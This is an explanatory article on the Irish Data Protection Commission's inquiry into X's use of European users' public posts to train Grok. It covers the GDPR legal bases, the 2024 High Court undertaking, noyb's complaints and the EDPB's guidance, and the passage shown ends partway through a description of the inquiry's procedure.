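# The Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok

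## How public posts on X came to train Grok

In April 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), opened a formal inquiry into the social media platform X. The DPC is examining whether X acted lawfully when it used public posts by people in Europe to train Grok, a family of AI models.

### The companies and the regulator

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the following year. His AI company xAI, founded in 2023, develops Grok. The name refers to both the chatbot on X and the large language models it runs on, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

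X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company responsible for the data of X's users in the EU, has to answer the DPC's questions, rather than xAI or X's American parent. When it announced the case, the Data Protection Commission (2025) noted that Grok's training data came from many sources and limited the inquiry to the part that XIUC controlled, which was personal data in publicly accessible posts by users in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

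The inquiry falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, which also applies in the three other EEA countries. Each of the thirty countries has its own regulator, so a platform that operates in all of them could have to answer to every regulator for the same conduct. To avoid this, the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the DPC is its "lead supervisory authority". The Irish case therefore covers posts written in Warsaw or Lisbon as well as Cork. Other regulators can object to the DPC's draft decision under the procedure described in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

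### Why the GDPR covers a public post

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A post under someone's real name qualifies, and so does a post under a pseudonym if somebody could reasonably work out who wrote it. A post can also be personal data about the people it mentions, some of whom may have no X account and so no settings to change.

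This definition covers information whether or not it is secret. The GDPR has no general exclusion for information that people have themselves made public, unlike several American privacy laws, including California's. Publication can still matter later in the analysis, for instance when a regulator asks what a user could reasonably have expected when posting.

Under the GDPR, "processing" means almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including collecting, storing, selecting, sending and deleting it. The "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing. For every use of the data, the controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. One is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which can permit a use without consent if the use passes a set of tests. Showing a post to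 other users and training a model on it are different uses, so a legal basis for the first does not automatically cover the second.

### From post to model

When a user publishes a post, X stores and displays it. X does not train Grok on posts from private accounts.

X then selects the data for training. Its help page about Grok defines the "public X data" it may use as public posts, their metadata (such as reposts and other engagement), public Spaces (live audio conversations), and public profile details such as the display name and bio. XIUC controls this data for European users. X lists the ways users can keep their data out of the selection, but does not explain on that page how it samples or cleans the rest, or whether it tries to remove posts that reveal details such as an illness.

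X then passes the data to xAI. X writes on its help page only that it "may share" public data with xAI, but there is firmer evidence that European posts were used to train Grok. XIUC, under its earlier name, described the practice to Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, whose *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) reports that the company was using posts by default for "training and fine-tuning Grok".

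Developers usually pre-train a language model on an enormous body of general text, which is the longest stage, and then fine-tune it on smaller and more selective material to shape how it responds. In July 2024 X stated on its help page, as quoted by Thurrott (2024), that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data (including public X posts)". xAI had pre-trained it on internet text up to the third quarter of 2023 and added X posts afterwards. A later version of the page omits that statement and refers more loosely to "publicly available sources". X therefore no longer rules out pre-training on posts there, though the change does not prove that xAI has since pre-trained a Grok model on them.

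X confirms only that Grok works by next-token prediction, so this description of training relies mostly on general knowledge about language models. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Training software splits a post into tokens and has the model assign a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for that prediction is −log p. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

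The finished model is a set of weights and contains no searchable list of posts. A single post usually has a very small effect, spread over many weights and mixed with the effects of everything else in the training data. But language models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them word for word, especially text that appears many times in the training data. A model is therefore more likely to memorise a joke that thousands of people copied than a remark that one person made once. How much particular Grok models memorised from European posts cannot be determined from general knowledge about language models.

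A post is also generally hard to remove from a trained model. Deleting the original or switching off a setting does not change the existing weights. A developer can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or try methods that remove its influence approximately. Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, tells its own users that switching off training does not affect models it has already trained. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb had this problem in mind in August 2024 when it accused X of "irreversibly" feeding Europeans' data into Grok (Euronews, 2024).

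Grok can also use a post without training on it. When someone asks the chatbot a question, it can search public posts in real time and use what it finds for that one answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, unlike training, which is the subject of the DPC's inquiry.

### The policy and the setting

X first added AI training to its privacy policy in 2023. The new wording, quoted in Fortune (2023), allowed the company to use the information it collected, along with publicly available information, "to help train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". The change took effect on 29 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Plans for AI on Collision Course With Latest US Privacy Laws* (2023). That wording did not name Grok or xAI, but Musk was more specific in public. He had said in July that xAI would train on public data from X, and when users asked about the policy,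 he replied that this would not include direct messages "or anything private", as Citi Newsroom reported.

The processing that led to the dispute ran from 7 May to 1 August 2024. Both dates come from the agreement by which X suspended its use of the data, as described in the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024). Some press accounts put the start in July, when users noticed the processing.

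On 26 July 2024, a post went viral pointing out that X had a setting for Grok training and had switched it on for everyone. According to noyb, many people appear to have learned of the training this way, and more than 60 million Europeans were affected (Fortune, 2024). X's Safety account replied the same day that all users could control whether their public posts were used for training. Wu quoted a DPC spokesperson as saying, "It took us by surprise that they were rolling this out."

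The setting covered a user's public posts and also their "interactions, inputs, and results" with Grok, meaning what they typed to the chatbot and what it replied. The Irish inquiry concerns only the posts. In July 2024 the mobile apps did not yet have the setting, so to switch it off a user had to open X in a web browser, go to "Privacy and safety" and then "Grok" in the settings, and uncheck a box. X has since moved the setting to "Grok & Third-party Collaborators", which is under "Privacy & Safety" and then "Data sharing and personalization".

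X warns that even if a user unchecks the box, it may still train on Grok conversations the user rates thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also warns that opting out does not stop a deployed model from learning through normal use, such as when Grok powers the user's recommendations.

It is less clear when users could first object. Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* reported that a help page with opt-out instructions had been live since at least May. XIUC gave the Swiss commissioner a later date, 16 July 2024. Both dates could be right. In its statement of 26 July, X described the control over public posts as an addition to "existing controls" over conversations with Grok, so the May instructions may have dealt only with those conversations, although Engadget read them more broadly. If XIUC's date is right, X trained on European posts for ten weeks before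 users could object through this setting. Anyone who found out from the viral post had less than a week to object before the period at issue ended.

In March 2025 the Swiss data protection commissioner closed an informal preliminary investigation, concluding that X met the requirements of Swiss law by offering the opt-out. X can fairly cite this as one regulator's acceptance of its approach, but it is weak guidance for the Irish case. Switzerland is outside the EEA, and its law, unlike Article 6 of the GDPR, does not generally require a private company to show a legal basis for each use of personal data.

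The matter went to court in Ireland within two weeks of the viral post. The case ended when X gave an undertaking (a binding promise to the court), and the court did not rule on whether the training had been lawful. X still trained on posts from American accounts by default in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

### Who owns X, and who answers for the data

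During the disputed months of 2024, X and xAI were separate companies, both controlled by Musk, and X supplied posts to xAI to train Grok. In March 2025 xAI acquired X (Quinn, 2025, *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI 'Data Grab'*), which brought them into one corporate group. The DPC opened its inquiry the following month.

Until 1 April 2025, the Irish company XIUC was called Twitter International Unlimited Company (TIUC), and documents from 2024 use that name. The company told the DPC that it changed its name as part of the rebranding from Twitter to X.

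X changed owners again in February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, and X with it (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). In May, Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI (China Daily, 2026, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*). SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for its AI business in its *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors.

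XIUC in Dublin remains responsible despite these changes of ownership. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decided on the processing, and a later sale of the parent company does not change who made the decisions in 2024. The DPC has continued to treat XIUC as the responsible company. Two weeks after the SpaceX deal, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into XIUC over sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok.

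## The 2024 High Court case and X's undertaking

The DPC took X to the High Court in Dublin eleven days after the viral post. It wanted a judge to stop the training while the DPC examined whether the training complied with the GDPR.

### An urgent power, used for the first time

The DPC relied on section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the national law that accompanies the GDPR. The DPC can itself ban a company from processing data, but it ordinarily does so in a decision at the end of an inquiry, which can take years. Section 134 lets it act faster by going to court. According to the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the DPC can use the section when it "considers that there is an urgent need to act" to protect people's rights until it can take further steps under data protection law.

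The DPC therefore has to make a case for urgency. The section does not require it to prove first that the company has broken the GDPR, and does not specify how much evidence the DPC needs. No earlier case had settled how much was enough, and the two sides strongly disputed it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI*.

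The High Court can make any order it considers appropriate. It can suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing, or stop the company from sending the data outside the EEA, either for a fixed period or until a specified event. The company normally gets notice and a chance to answer. If the DPC believes that processing must stop immediately, it can ask for an interim order in the company's absence, which lasts at most seven working days. In X's case, the DPC applied with notice.

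The DPC had held the power since 2018 but had never used it, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. In two earlier disputes over AI, the DPC had not needed to go to court. In June 2024, Meta put off launching its AI models in Europe after the DPC told it to delay, and Google agreed to delay and change its Gemini chatbot, according to Halpin's *X agrees to not use some EU user data to train AI*. X refused a similar request, which probably explains why it became the first company to face an application under section 134.

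The DPC has given two dates for that application. Its statement at the end of the case gives 8 August 2024 (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The case summary in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives 6 August in a table and 8 August in the text below it. The case was in court by Tuesday 6 August, when Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds gave the DPC permission to serve its papers on X at short notice, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024). Both sides argued before her two days later.

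### The arguments in court

The DPC told the court that X was processing the data of millions of Europeans in breach of the GDPR. It accepted that X had by then introduced some safeguards, including an opt-out. But X had started training before they were in place, so it had used, and was still using, the data of many people who had not had a chance to object in time. The DPC also expected X to launch a new version of Grok, trained on the same data, in August, and said this would make the problem worse. According to the Irish Times, the DPC claimed that X had refused to stop the processing or postpone the launch.

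The DPC's barrister said the matter had become urgent once X confirmed in correspondence that it had begun processing the data in May. In a complaint written after the hearing, noyb said that X had been consulting the DPC since September 2023 under Article 36 of the GDPR, which covers high-risk processing, and had apparently started training without telling the regulator. The website Privacy-Web has published the complaint in full. X said it had worked with the DPC since late 2023 and been "fully transparent", in a statement quoted in Irish Legal News' *DPC launches High Court proceedings over X's AI tool*.

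X denied any breach. Its barrister said users had been able to object from the start, by making their accounts private or contacting the company directly. X presented the setting it added in mid-July as an improvement on those options, and said "a technical mistake" had kept the setting from reaching all users immediately, according to the Irish news site The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*. The earlier options were of limited use because people who had not heard about the training had no reason to use them, and making an account private also hides their posts from the public.

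X also said it had trained Grok on less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. Without the total, that percentage does not show how many posts or people were involved. The DPC replied that "processing" under the GDPR covers much more than storing data. The GDPR has no exemption for using a small share of a large collection, though scale can affect how serious a breach is.

X called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian" and argued that they would stop it performing essential platform functions in Europe. Grok was then available only to paying subscribers, but the DPC had asked for orders covering the development and training of "any machine learning, large language or other AI systems" used by the company. Social networks commonly use machine learning to rank posts and catch spam, so such orders might have reached well beyond Grok.

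Outside court, X complained that the order "singles out X without any justification" while other companies scraped the web to train AI "with no regard for user privacy". The DPC had already pressed Meta and Google over their AI plans, and later in 2024 it opened an inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 model. Only X faced a High Court application, but it had also refused to pause.

At the hearing on 8 August, X asked for more time. It had received the papers only two days earlier, and said it would need complex technical evidence, probably from an expert, to show that it had trained Grok lawfully. The DPC answered that the processing was not complex. Reynolds was reluctant to adjourn, because X had begun training in May and had not offered the new opt-out until mid-July. She told X that she would first need "a certain form of undertaking", and X gave one.

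In remarks that the Data Protection Commission later published, Reynolds said, "So clearly I am satisfied that there is an urgency to this application." She was deciding whether the matter was urgent and did not rule on whether X had broken the GDPR. In the same remarks, she said that X "seems to have accepted" that the improved safeguards were necessary. Pinsent Masons went further, reporting that the court held that they should have been in place throughout.

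### What X promised

X's undertaking of 8 August was to last only until the case returned to court in September. Its barrister said that the processing would stop at 10.30 the next morning. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) gives the narrowest reliable description of the suspension, limiting it to personal data in Europeans' public posts that X processed to train Grok "between 7 May 2024 and 1 August 2024".

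On 4 September, X replaced this with a permanent undertaking that the data from that period "shall be deleted and not processed", according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*. X's barrister, Declan McGrath, said the company had already deleted the data. The DPC agreed to end the case, and Reynolds struck it out, closing it without deciding the dispute. On the same day, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, for a general opinion on AI training.

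Many readers thought X had permanently stopped training on European posts. Desmarais (2024), in *Irish court drops privacy case after X agrees to never use EU, users' tweets*, described a permanent end to collecting EU users' data for AI training. A year later, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025) still said X had agreed to "permanently cease processing EU/EEA user data for this purpose". The DPC's own wording may have contributed, because its September 2024 announcement said X would follow the August undertaking "on a permanent basis" but did not repeat the dates that limited the undertaking.

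The narrow version is better supported. It appears in the DPC's August statement and in The Irish Times' report from the September hearing, and it fits the annual report's reference to "an identified body of personal data". It also fits the argument in court. Halpin described the data as what X had collected before users could withdraw consent, and Pinsent Masons reported that the DPC accepted X's safeguards from July onwards as adequate. The DPC was therefore mainly trying to deal with data X had used before those safeguards worked properly. The end date of 1 August may be when the new opt-out had reached everyone.

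The dates refer to when X processed a post, which may be years after the user wrote it. The undertaking therefore covers a 2015 post that X used for training in June 2024, but not a post written in June 2024 that X first used for training that autumn. If X's 0.001% figure refers to the same data, the undertaking covers fewer than one in 100,000 European posts.

The undertaking therefore does not stop X from training on other European posts that it selected after 1 August 2024, though the GDPR still applies to that training. The reported wording also does not cover users' conversations with Grok. The undertaking came from X's Irish company, the only defendant, so it did not directly bind xAI, which was then a separate company.

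X suspended the processing by giving the High Court an undertaking, and the court made no order under section 134 requiring it to stop. Irish Legal News' *X to suspend use of EU users' data for training AI chatbot* called this a "voluntary undertaking", which somewhat overstates X's freedom, since the judge had made an undertaking a condition of the adjournment that X wanted. The promise has legal force because breaking an undertaking to a court can be contempt. No court decided in this case whether the training was lawful. The Data Protection Commission took up that question in its 2025 inquiry.

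### Models already trained

Deleting the posts did not undo any training that X and xAI had completed, because it did not change the models' weights. The Irish Times reported a promise to delete data but did not mention withdrawing or retraining a model, and neither did the DPC in its two statements or its annual report.

It is unclear which model was involved. On 8 August, Reynolds said that X was using the data to train "the Grok 1 I think it is", while the DPC was worried about the version due later that month. xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the temporary undertaking. Even if xAI had already trained that model on the European posts, the reported terms did not require it to withhold the model.

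noyb raised this problem at the time, warning that it was unclear what had happened to EU data already fed into the system, according to Fortune's *EU privacy group None of Your Business files complaints in eight European* (2024) countries. McGrath's later assurance that X had deleted the data answers only part of that concern, because it concerns the training data and leaves open what the models had learned from it.

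### noyb's complaints

On 12 August 2024, between the two hearings, noyb filed complaints against X in nine countries. Euronews listed them as Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The text on Privacy-Web alleges breaches of ten articles of the GDPR:

| Articles | Subject | noyb's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Basic principles of data protection | X named no specific purpose for the training and set no limit on the amount or age of the data |
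| 6 | Legal basis | X had no legitimate interest that could justify the training, and needed consent |
| 9 | Sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | X probably could not separate this data from the rest |
| 12 and 13 | Information for users | X did not clearly explain the training, and users needed seven steps to opt out |
| 17, 18, 19 and 21 | Erasure, restriction and objection | X could not remove a person's data from a trained model, so an objection would come too late |
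| 25 | Data protection by design and by default | X built in no adequate limits, such as an opt-in |

noyb wrote much of this from the outside, using X's public policies and what it heard at the hearing, and asked the regulators to establish the details. Some of its allegations therefore describe what X's policy allowed more than what X is known to have done. The policy did not rule out training on private messages, for instance, but Musk had said that X would not use them.

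noyb also thought the DPC was avoiding the main legal question. Its chairman, Max Schrems, said that the regulator "seems to take action around the edges", concentrating on safeguards and X's lack of cooperation, in remarks quoted in Neowin's *noyb hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices*. By negotiating over an opt-out, noyb argued, the DPC appeared to accept that X could train on people's data without their consent.

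This criticism has some merit, since the DPC had accepted the July safeguards as adequate. But Schrems acknowledged that the court papers were not public, and press reports show that the DPC alleged breaches of the GDPR. Section 134 also made urgency the immediate issue, so the DPC had good reason to concentrate on the weeks when the safeguards were missing. And noyb's own view that only consent can justify such training was open to dispute. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent regulatory developments in training artificial intelligence (AI) models under the GDPR* noted that it was "not universally held".

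According to Digital Watch's *NOYB files complaint against X over AI data use*, X had not responded to the complaints when they were first reported but intended to work with the DPC on AI issues. On 4 September, DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland said the EDPB's opinion would help the regulator handle the complaints it had received about AI training by various companies.

noyb had asked for faster action under Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national regulator take temporary measures for up to three months in exceptional circumstances. Austria's regulator rejected that request on 20 August 2024 and began the procedure for passing the case to the DPC, according to an online case log, noyb's *C087-01 Twitter International Unlimited Company*. Ten months later the DPC asked for the complainant's earlier correspondence with X's data protection officer, and noyb replied that there was none.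 noyb still listed its Dutch complaint as pending 21 months after filing it.

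## What the inquiry examines: legal basis, purpose and transparency

The Data Protection Commission announced its inquiry on 11 April 2025 and named lawfulness and transparency among the subjects. Its *Annual Report 2025* added purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not reuse data in a way incompatible with the original purpose for collecting it.

The inquiry covers only the public posts that XIUC controlled, not text that xAI gathered from the rest of the web. The DPC has referred to "a range of" GDPR provisions without publishing a full list. The three subjects correspond most naturally to Article 5 (basic principles), Article 6 (legal basis) and Articles 12 to 14 (information for users), but this is an inference. The DPC also has not published the dates of the processing it is examining, so the inquiry could extend beyond the weeks covered by X's 2024 undertaking.

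An invented example illustrates the rules. In March 2019 Claire, a woman in Lyon, writes a public post: "Good luck to my friend Paul Mercier, who starts chemotherapy tomorrow." Paul has never had an account on the platform. In May 2024 XIUC selects the post, and xAI trains Grok on it.

### Legitimate interests

Under the GDPR, consent needs a clear affirmative act, so users do not consent by failing to switch off a setting. X therefore almost certainly relies on legitimate interests.

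The main guidance on using legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the DPC had requested. The opinion does not decide individual cases, but regulators have to take "utmost account" of it. It came out after the disputed training, though it interprets rules that had applied since 2018. The EDPB noted that the GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal bases, which weakens noyb's argument that X had to ask permission. X still has to pass a three-step test to rely on legitimate interests.

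X must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. One of the EDPB's examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users, so X should meet this requirement if it described its aim that precisely.

The processing must also be necessary. X has to show that training on the posts serves its aim and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The amount of data matters, so X's claim to have used less than 0.001% of European public posts helps its case, but personal data is also easier to remove from a small sample. The EDPB lists replacing real names with fake ones as a possible safeguard and considers it particularly suitable for training language models. If Paul's name were replaced, Grok could still learn from Claire's post how people wish each other luck.

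Finally, the DPC has to weigh X's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the posts. It can consider how private the data is, how many people the training affects and what might happen to them. Much depends on what those people could reasonably have expected when X collected the data. Claire chose to post publicly, which favours X. But she posted four years before X's privacy policy mentioned AI training, and Paul may not know that the post exists. Even for newer posts, the EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users expect the processing.

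Anyone whose data a company uses on this legal basis has a right to object under Article 21. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. X's setting does not require users to give a reason. The EDPB counts an unconditional opt-out as a safeguard if the company offers it before processing starts. It also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it.

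XIUC says it introduced the opt-out setting on 16 July 2024, which was too late for Claire's post, and Paul could never have used it. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training, because an objection achieves so little by then.

### Purpose limitation

Twitter collected Claire's post in order to publish it. Unless she consented to the new use or a specific law allowed it, XIUC has to show that training Grok was compatible with that original purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors:

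| Factor | Claire's post |
|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak: publishing a message does not require training a model on it, though X can argue that Grok is part of the same service |
| Context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the company | Mixed: Claire used the service and chose a public setting, but Paul had no relationship with it |
| Nature of the data | Against X: the post reveals an illness |
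| Possible consequences for the people concerned | Uncertain: Grok probably did not memorise one post, but repeating it could expose Paul's illness to strangers |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation | Unknown: X has not said publicly whether it removed names or filtered out health details |

The EDPB left this test out of its opinion and told regulators to assess for themselves whether it applies. The DPC therefore has less guidance on it than on legitimate interests.

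The result could depend on when a post was written. X's policy has mentioned AI training since 29 September 2023, so X can argue that training was one of the purposes it collected later posts for. If that argument succeeded, X would not need a compatibility test, but the purpose it stated would have to be specific enough. The EDPB expects a developer to explain what type of model it is building and what the model should be able to do, and X's policy was much vaguer than that.

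X could also cite recital 50 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles. The recital indicates that reusing data for a purpose compatible with the original one needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed its collection. If the DPC accepted that reading, X could defend the training without separately passing the legitimate interests test. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the recital applies, and the DPC has listed lawfulness and purpose limitation as separate subjects of the inquiry.

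### Transparency

Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person the data is about. At the time of collection, the company must identify itself and explain its purposes, its legal basis and any legitimate interests it relies on. It must also disclose the recipients or categories of recipients, any transfers outside the EEA, how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has. If the company later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must explain that purpose first.

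Claire should therefore have learned of the training before May 2024. X can cite its 2023 policy change, but a user would have had to read the policy closely to connect its general wording with a post from 2019. Article 21 also requires a company to bring the right to object explicitly to people's attention, separately from other information. X has little evidence that it did this before July.

Article 14 applies to Paul, because the company got his data from somebody else. The company must usually inform him within one month, or by the time it first discloses the data to another recipient if that comes sooner, and, again, it must announce any new purpose in advance. An exception applies if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. X could reasonably invoke it for Paul, since it probably has no way to contact him, but it would still have to protect his interests,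 for example by publishing the information. The EDPB wants regulators to apply the exception strictly.

### The extra rule on health data

Claire's post also raises a problem under Article 9, which prohibits processing health data and other sensitive information unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so X would need an Article 9 exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6.

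The most useful exception for X covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice requires that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. A post from a public account may meet that standard, so X could argue that the exception applied if Claire had written about her own chemotherapy, but she wrote about Paul, who published nothing.

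In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court said that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Read literally, this rule would make it very hard to train lawfully on any large collection of social media posts.

Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Article 9 is in scope. The DPC's public descriptions of the case don't mention it, though an inquiry into "lawfulness" could include it. noyb raised the issue in its 2024 complaints. The DPC reported that it raised the issue with LinkedIn in 2025 over similar plans, and that the company added filters for potentially sensitive content. The DPC has very likely at least asked X about it.

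### Whether the rules follow the data into the model

If XIUC used the posts unlawfully, Grok is not necessarily unlawful too. That depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. In the EDPB's view, a model's weights can retain some of the personal data it was trained on, even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that the data could come out in response to a prompt, even by accident. Regulators should not accept a company's assertion alone as proof that its model is anonymous. They should consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They should also look at how the developer filtered the data and tested the model against known attacks, such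 as attempts to work out whether a particular record was in the training set.

Grok's access to live posts makes this harder to test. If someone asks the chatbot about Paul and it mentions chemotherapy, it may have found Claire's post through a search. An investigator would have to switch off search to learn whether the information was in the weights. People with access to the weights can also try more kinds of attack. xAI published the weights of a Grok-2 model in August 2025, but it is not known whether that model was trained on the disputed European posts.

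The EDPB described three situations in which a company has trained a model unlawfully:

- The model retains personal data and the same controller goes on to use it. The earlier breach can make the later use unlawful too, depending on the circumstances.
- The model retains personal data and a different controller uses it. Regulators should ask whether that company properly checked how the developer had obtained the data.
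- The developer has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR does not then apply to the model's operation, although a regulator can still act against the original training.

None of these situations fits Grok exactly, because XIUC held the posts and xAI built the model. If the two companies decided together to train Grok on the posts, they were probably joint controllers of the training, and the first situation would apply to either of them when it used the model. If XIUC decided only to supply the posts, it would be responsible for selecting and sharing them, and xAI for what it did with them afterwards. XIUC would then be closer to the second situation when it offered Grok to users on X.

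XIUC described the training to the Swiss commissioner as its own use of the data, which suggests it was more than a supplier. xAI could hardly claim ignorance in any case, because Musk controlled both companies and the High Court case was public. The companies' 2025 merger does not change which of them decided what in 2024. If the DPC found that XIUC had acted unlawfully, anyone using the model would have to take that into account, unless the model was anonymous.

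### Meta, LinkedIn and the Swiss decision

The closest comparison is Meta's training, which also used public posts by adults and let people object instead of asking for consent. But after pausing in 2024, Meta returned to the Data Protection Commission (DPC) with new documents in February 2025. According to the DPC, Meta notified all users in both years, gave them more time and simplified its objection form. It also added measures to remove identifying details and to filter both the training data and the model's output. Meta began training at the end of May 2025.

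The DPC did not try to stop Meta, but said it "has not approved or found compliant" the training. It used the same words about LinkedIn, which had agreed to use less data and to do more to exclude users under 18. Both companies had gone through the DPC's supervision process, which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. X can say that the DPC has tolerated training on public posts without consent, but not that the DPC has declared it lawful.

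The Higher Regional Court in Cologne went further on 23 May 2025, when it refused a consumer association's request for an injunction against Meta. After a preliminary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and had no less intrusive alternative that was equally effective. On sensitive data about third parties, it reasoned that the Article 9 prohibition takes effect when the person concerned asks for removal, an approach the EU's Court of Justice had developed for search engines. Under that approach, the prohibition would not take effect for Claire's post until Paul asked X to remove it. But the ruling came in urgent proceedings, does not bind the DPC and concerned a company that had warned its users in advance.

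Only one of these decisions, the Swiss commissioner's acceptance of X's opt-out in March 2025, is about Grok itself. The commissioner looked at how transparent the training was and how users could refuse it, and said that users share responsibility for using the settings available to them. That reasoning does not help people like Paul, who have no settings, and it barely covers the weeks before 16 July 2024.

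### The case for and against X

X's best argument is that the GDPR permits this kind of training in principle. The EDPB accepts that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, and the Cologne court accepted that training one can require public posts. People who post publicly on X choose to address strangers. X says it used a tiny fraction of the posts, and it now lets users opt out without giving a reason. During the court case, the DPC treated the safeguards from July 2024 as adequate. If the DPC still holds that view, X has a reasonable defence for training on recent posts by users who had notice and a working opt-out.

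The case against X is strongest for the training between 7 May and 16 July 2024, before X introduced the new setting or prominently told users what it was doing. X blamed a technical mistake for the setting's uneven rollout in July, but that does not explain the lack of a setting or prominent notice in the preceding weeks. Meta's notices show that a large platform could do better, although Meta issued them later and under pressure from the regulator. Training on old posts also raises the problem of purpose, and training on posts about other people affects those who could not opt out. Even a well-designed setting would not have solved the Article 9 problem.

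A split result therefore seems more likely than a complete win for either side. The DPC could accept legitimate interests as a possible basis for training Grok and still find that X failed the balancing test or its duty to inform people during those first weeks. Its view of X's later training is harder to predict without knowing which dates the inquiry covers and how X filtered the data.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

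EU legislation may soon settle part of this argument. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One of them, Article 88c, would state in the GDPR that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI. Another would create an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

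In April 2026, the member states explicitly opposed the new article in their draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed course by 21 October, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position, with the AI provision now numbered Article 88bis. The provision would allow companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. The position also includes safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data for training, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

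Supporters and critics disagree about how much this would change. Cornelißen points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, so the article would confirm a disputed practice. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" that would automatically make AI processing lawful. That probably overstates the effect, because the new article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains the balancing test. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger, because the right to object and the general duty to take protective measures, which the text mentions, would apply anyway.

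None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the member states, and Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. A new article would not normally apply to training done in 2024. X could cite it as a sign that lawmakers accept legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI, and its critics could reply that lawmakers would not need to change the law if it already clearly allowed this.

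## How the inquiry is decided, X's response and the position in December 2026

The DPC opened the inquiry under section 110 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows it to investigate a company on its own initiative. Unlike the 2024 court application, this kind of inquiry ends with a decision on whether the company broke the GDPR.

### The steps to a decision

The DPC first sends the company a notice of commencement. It then gathers information, mostly through rounds of written questions, and can also inspect the company's offices, as it did at TikTok in November 2025. In an earlier inquiry, TikTok had maintained that it stored no European users' data in China. In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft decision to other regulators, TikTok admitted that it had stored some there, and the DPC opened a second inquiry into the new facts. The DPC similarly depends on X's answers, because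 few people outside X and xAI know which posts the companies used.

The DPC next writes a preliminary draft decision with its legal analysis and provisional findings. The company can dispute these in written submissions before the DPC completes its draft decision.

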